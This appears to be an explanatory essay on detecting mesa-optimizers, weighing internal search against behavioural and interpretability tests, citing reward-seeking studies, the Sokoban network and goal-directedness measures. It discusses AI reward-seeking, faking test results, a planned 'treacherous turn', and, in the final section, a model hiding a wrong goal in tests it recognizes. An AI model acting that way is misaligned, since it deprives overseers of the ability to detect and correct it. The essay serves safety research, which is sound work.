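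Van der Weij and colleagues' main example of such a strategy is reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. It differs from reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. An agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of what a reward is. A model might also consider faking a test result, conclude that the grader would notice, and do the task properly. That model has compared two options and sought reward without hacking it.

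The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught them that their grader would reward one behavior while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by a course participant writing as vigji (2026), tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

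## Is the line between search and control a sound basis for detecting mesa-optimization?

An inspector who has to decide whether a trained network is dangerous could look for a search inside it. Set out as premises, the argument for doing so is:

1. A mesa-optimizer searches internally for options that score high on an objective of its own.
2. An internal search leaves traces that an inspector can find.
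3. A network that does not search is not the danger.
4. Therefore, an inspector who finds a search has found the danger, and one who finds no search can trust the network.

The first premise is true by definition. The claim that only searching networks are dangerous is false in general, because a policy can skilfully pursue a wrong goal without comparing plans. The claim is more plausible for planned deception, which seems to require comparing outcomes.

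Even if all three premises were true, half of the conclusion would not follow, because a network that searches could still be harmless. The premises would imply only that every dangerous network searches.

### Searching without a goal, and a goal without searching

We can say that a system pursues a goal of its own if it keeps bringing about some outcome as circumstances change, even when its training objective calls for a different outcome. It may do this with or without an internal search.

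| | Pursues a goal of its own | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches internally** | A planner that looks for red things when its developers wanted it to find doors | A network that solves regression problems in its activations |
| **Does not search** | A rule that says "go to the nearest key, and open any chest on the way" | A bottle cap |

The recurrent Sokoban network is a real but mild example of the top left cell. Taufeeque and colleagues present it as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. When the network scores routes, it leaves out the training reward's penalty for each step. This mismatch does little harm because the network usually takes the shorter route.

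The regression network would cause a false alarm. As Taufeeque and colleagues recount, von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers fit a linear model to the examples in their input, and that they are therefore mesa-optimizers for the regression loss. Suppose the input gives the answer 2 for $x = 1$ and 4 for $x = 2$, then asks about $x = 3$. The network needs a slope $w$ that makes $wx$ close to the given answers. Starting from $w = 0$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 repeats

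$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i$$

and the slope goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. The answer for $x = 3$ goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 on its way to 6. A simple form of attention can carry out the first step, because the new answer is a weighted sum of the answers in the examples.

Gradient descent is one of Ivan Vendrov's central examples of search, and the objective here is the squared error. But this objective concerns only the numbers in the input, and minimizing it does not steer anything in the world. Taufeeque and colleagues do not count this minimization as agentic behaviour.

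An inspector looking for search would miss the rule about keys and chests, because it involves no search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski warned that a learned system might optimize powerfully as a controller and be severely misaligned without any internal selection. He thought such a system would not carry out an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can safely stop, but he cautioned that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

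Demski calls plants relatively agentic, but Hubinger and colleagues say plants are not trying to achieve anything.

How much the false alarms and misses matter depends on how common each kind of network is. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 networks are dangerous and 8 of those search, while another 292 search for harmless purposes. A perfect test for search would flag 300 networks, only 8 of them dangerous, and miss 2 dangerous ones. A test that detects 90% of searching networks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 305 networks, about 7 of them dangerous, and miss about 3 dangerous ones. Improving the test for search therefore hardly helps, and the inspector needs to know what each search is for.

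### Can inspectors find a search?

Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand and labelled 75. Twenty represent future movements of boxes, ten represent those of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The remaining labelled channels represent objects or the agent's next action. To show that routes compete with each other, the team also had to trace the weights between channels and cut some of them.

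An overlapping team had earlier studied the same network and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. So even in a small, closely studied network, failing to find a search was poor evidence that there was none. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes the same point about interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

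It is also hard to know what to look for. *Searching for Search* concedes that researchers do not know what search is in general. There are probably many more kinds of search algorithm beyond the familiar examples, and a network could use one that nobody would recognize.

Much larger networks make all of this harder, and two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The Anthropic team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary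 line of defence.

Search in text should be easier to find, since anyone can read it. But Lindsey reports that more of the models' thinking now happens outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. An inspector who read only the text could miss a comparison the model made in its activations.

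Some newer tools examine what a model represents instead of which algorithm it runs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A more informative description allows a better reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not say so. It also helped automated auditors investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

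A tool like this might reveal a wrong goal whether or not the model searches for ways to achieve it. However, training rewards accurate reconstructions rather than true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

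Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers have mistaken fixable problems for a basic feature of neural networks. In InceptionV1, an image network that early interpretability research relied on, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them do. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in far larger models are understandable too. If this is right, inspection will become much easier, but inspectors will still have to work out how the neurons combine into an algorithm, as they did with the Sokoban channels.

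### What would an imitation of search pass?

An inspector could test a network for signs of search instead of reading the whole network. Researchers have used or suggested at least five such tests. Each one gives a false positive on some system that doesn't search and a false negative on some system that does.

| Test | Passes without searching | Searches but fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour on familiar tasks | A table of stored moves | A planner with a wrong map |
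| A probe can read future moves | A policy that has memorized a route | A search whose candidates are threats or subproblems |
| Editing the plan changes the action | A program that follows written directions | A planner that computes the plan again and overwrites the edit |
| More computation improves the result | A procedure that blocks off dead ends | A search that already finishes in one pass |
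| Behaviour adapts to a new objective | A table with an entry for every exit | Standard Stockfish, when the game is Horde |

Good results on familiar tasks are the weakest evidence that a network is searching. Training selects for these results, so a policy that closely imitates a planner will achieve them with or without searching.

Probes can show that a network represents its future moves, but not how it arrived at them. If a policy has memorized the route 1-2-5-6-3 through the nine-square maze, a probe could still correctly read from its activations at square 1 that the third step leads to square 6. The evidence of search is stronger if a probe finds a second route that the policy later rejects. Cruz found signs of two lines of play in a chess network, but the network may have evaluated each separately.

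A probe may also pick up information that the network does not use. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the Sokoban agent's next move by editing either along the directions that earlier probes had learned or the path channels directly. For the agent's own movements, probe-based edits succeeded 20.7% of the time and channel edits 53.2%. For box movements, the rates were 82.5% and 86.3%. They attribute the difference to the probes giving weight to some channels that merely correlated with the plan.

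Editing a plan can show that the plan controls behaviour, but not that a search produced it. A driver following written directions will turn left if someone changes "right" to "left" on the page, even if the driver never compared routes. To test for search, researchers have to interfere with the process that produces the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues did this by cutting the connections between two competing routes, and their result is much better evidence that routes are being compared than a change of direction after an edit. Bush and colleagues, who edited the plan itself, describe their evidence for search as suggestive.

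**Extra thinking time** helps any procedure that needs many steps, whether or not it compares options.

Changing the objective is a more demanding test if training could not have covered the new objective. A table with an entry for every pair of start and exit still works when the exit moves, but it can't give the longest route to square 3 that never enters a square twice, which is 1-4-7-8-9-6-3. A system that answers many unusual requests of this kind probably has something like a general-purpose search. Failure is much weaker evidence that a system does not search, since it may search very well for one fixed goal.

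A policy that acted exactly like a planner in every situation would be just as dangerous. For safety, the difference between the two matters mainly because knowing which one a system is could help people predict behaviour they have not been able to test.

### Does structure predict behaviour in new situations?

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. They define mesa-optimizers by their structure because everything has a behavioural objective, though it may be useless. For example, a bottle cap's behavioural objective could be to behave like a bottle cap, and knowing this would not help anyone predict what it does.

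A mesa-optimizer computes its behaviour from its mesa-objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective when its circumstances change. Suppose two planners have learned to solve mazes in which the exit is always in the top right corner. One scores routes by how close they end to the exit, and the other by how close they end to the corner. They behave identically in training. An inspector who can read the scoring rules knows, without testing either planner, that they will choose different routes once the exit moves.

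The Sokoban network offers some support for this. Taufeeque and colleagues used what they learned about how it extends its routes to make it take a longer route than necessary. They also scaled up the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a 40×40 level, far larger than any in its training.

But they needed a detailed account of the mechanism to do this. If they had known only that the network searches, they could not have predicted which route it would choose, or that its routes fade on large boards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists better predictions about AI systems among the uses of interpretability that researchers have not yet mastered.

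The argument also has a gap, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They say their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. One part of a network might search in pursuit of one goal while the rules that suggest options to it reflect another.

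### Giving a search a new goal

Finding a search might also let developers correct a network's goal. John Wentworth proposes this in a 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search and that the network has an internal concept of something its developers would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. Under those assumptions, developers with good enough tools could find both and make the concept the goal of the search.

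Setting a mesa-optimizer's objective directly would remove the inner alignment problem, the possibility that this objective differs from the one its developers trained it on. The developers would still have to choose a good objective, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous. They would probably also have to set the objective repeatedly during training, starting before the search had fully formed, so that a misaligned system did not emerge first.

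Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people worry about would contain such a search. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the optimization happens in generating good ones. If the part that generates plans is still suited to the old goal, changing the goal used to choose among them may have little effect.

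A* has a version of this problem if someone changes its target in the nine-square maze from square 3 to square 7 but keeps the old estimate of the remaining steps, which is the distance to square 3 ignoring walls.

| Estimate used | Squares examined, in order |
|---|---|
| Distance to square 3 (old target) | 1, 2, 5, 6, 3, 4, 7 |
| Distance to square 7 (new target) | 1, 4, 7 |

The search still finds the new exit, but it examines seven squares instead of three. It would have failed if it had had time to examine only four.

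Wentworth replied that a system can generate such estimates for itself. Ignoring the walls gives a usable estimate for any target in any maze, so the method is specific to the environment rather than to one goal. Another reader countered that if someone changed Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames and everything it had learned about which positions win would be useless. This reader expected specialized methods to be so much faster that general ones could not compete. Others answered that the most dangerous AI systems will be those that generalize widely, so their methods should also work for new goals.

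Shah and Wentworth partly converged. Wentworth had in mind a search that breaks a problem into subproblems and calls itself on each, so developers would need to change only the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained network could work this way, though he still expected search to play a minor role. They still disagreed about whether one could retarget an adult human, given full access to the brain. Wentworth thought one could, since people already take on tasks as varied as moderating debates and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, but Shah thought one probably could not.

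The Sokoban experiments do not settle this, because editing the network's plan sent boxes along different routes towards the same goal. Changing a language model's prompt gives it a new task without necessarily changing its objective. If the model follows prompts only because doing so serves some other objective, that objective stays the same.

### Measures that do not depend on search

Other researchers start from what a system does, regardless of how it does it. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that would be very low for bottle caps and high for systems with complicated feedback, even those that never search. Adam Shimi, commenting on Demski's post, preferred the terms internal and external optimization. Internal optimization is search. External optimization, following Alex Flint's definition, is a system's tendency to reach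 a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way.

By this definition, the maze table and its walker together are an external optimizer. The walker reaches square 3 from any square, and if someone moves it to another square, it heads for square 3 again. It does the same when the exit has moved to square 7, so moving the walker also shows that its goal is the corner and not the exit. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it does not go back on the bottle after someone removes it.

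#### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone swaps two of the maze controls at square 1, so that "right" moves the walker down to square 4 and "down" moves it right to square 2. A planner that knows about the change presses "down", while the old table still outputs "right" and sends the walker to the wrong square.

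If someone trained a new table with the rewired controls, however, its entry would be "down". So the table passes only if its training counts as part of the system. A frozen policy can also pass without searching, if it receives the wiring as an input and has learned the right response to each version. The test identifies systems that adapt their actions to the consequences, and this ability is closer to what makes a wrong goal dangerous than the ability to compare options.

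#### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For a single choice among $|A|$ actions, a simplified version of their measure is

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}} - \log_2 \frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

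Here $\pi$ is the system's policy and $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ for the proposed goal. The first logarithm scores the predictions of a model that favours better actions, and a larger $\beta$ makes that preference stronger. The second logarithm scores random guessing.

From square 1 of the maze, a policy can move to square 2 or square 4. If the goal is to reach square 3, the first move has a value of −4 and the second has a value of −6. A policy that always moves to square 2 scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A policy that does so 88% of the time scores 0.47 bits, and one that chooses by coin toss scores 0. The table and a planner that makes the same moves both score 1 bit, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

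Scoring goals by how well they predict a policy's moves can also expose a wrong goal, without establishing whether the policy searches. While the exit is on square 3, "reach the exit" and "reach the corner" predict the old policy's move equally well. After the exit moves to square 7, the policy still moves to square 2, so the score for "reach the corner" stays at 1 bit and the score for "reach the exit" falls to 0.

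The score depends on which goals one considers. If they include "make exactly the moves that this system makes", every deterministic policy gets a perfect score, and the goal is as empty as the bottle cap's objective. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals that concern chosen features of the environment. Someone also has to think of moving the exit, because the two goals predict the same moves until then.

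Behavioural tests are least reliable for a system that recognizes them. A model that compares the results of revealing and hiding its goal could hide it in every test it notices, which would keep its score for the wrong goal low. Models can notice tests, since Claude Opus 4.6 privately took its situation to be a test in some cases. To detect a goal that a model hides this way, inspectors would need evidence from its activations, either of the comparison or of the goal itself.
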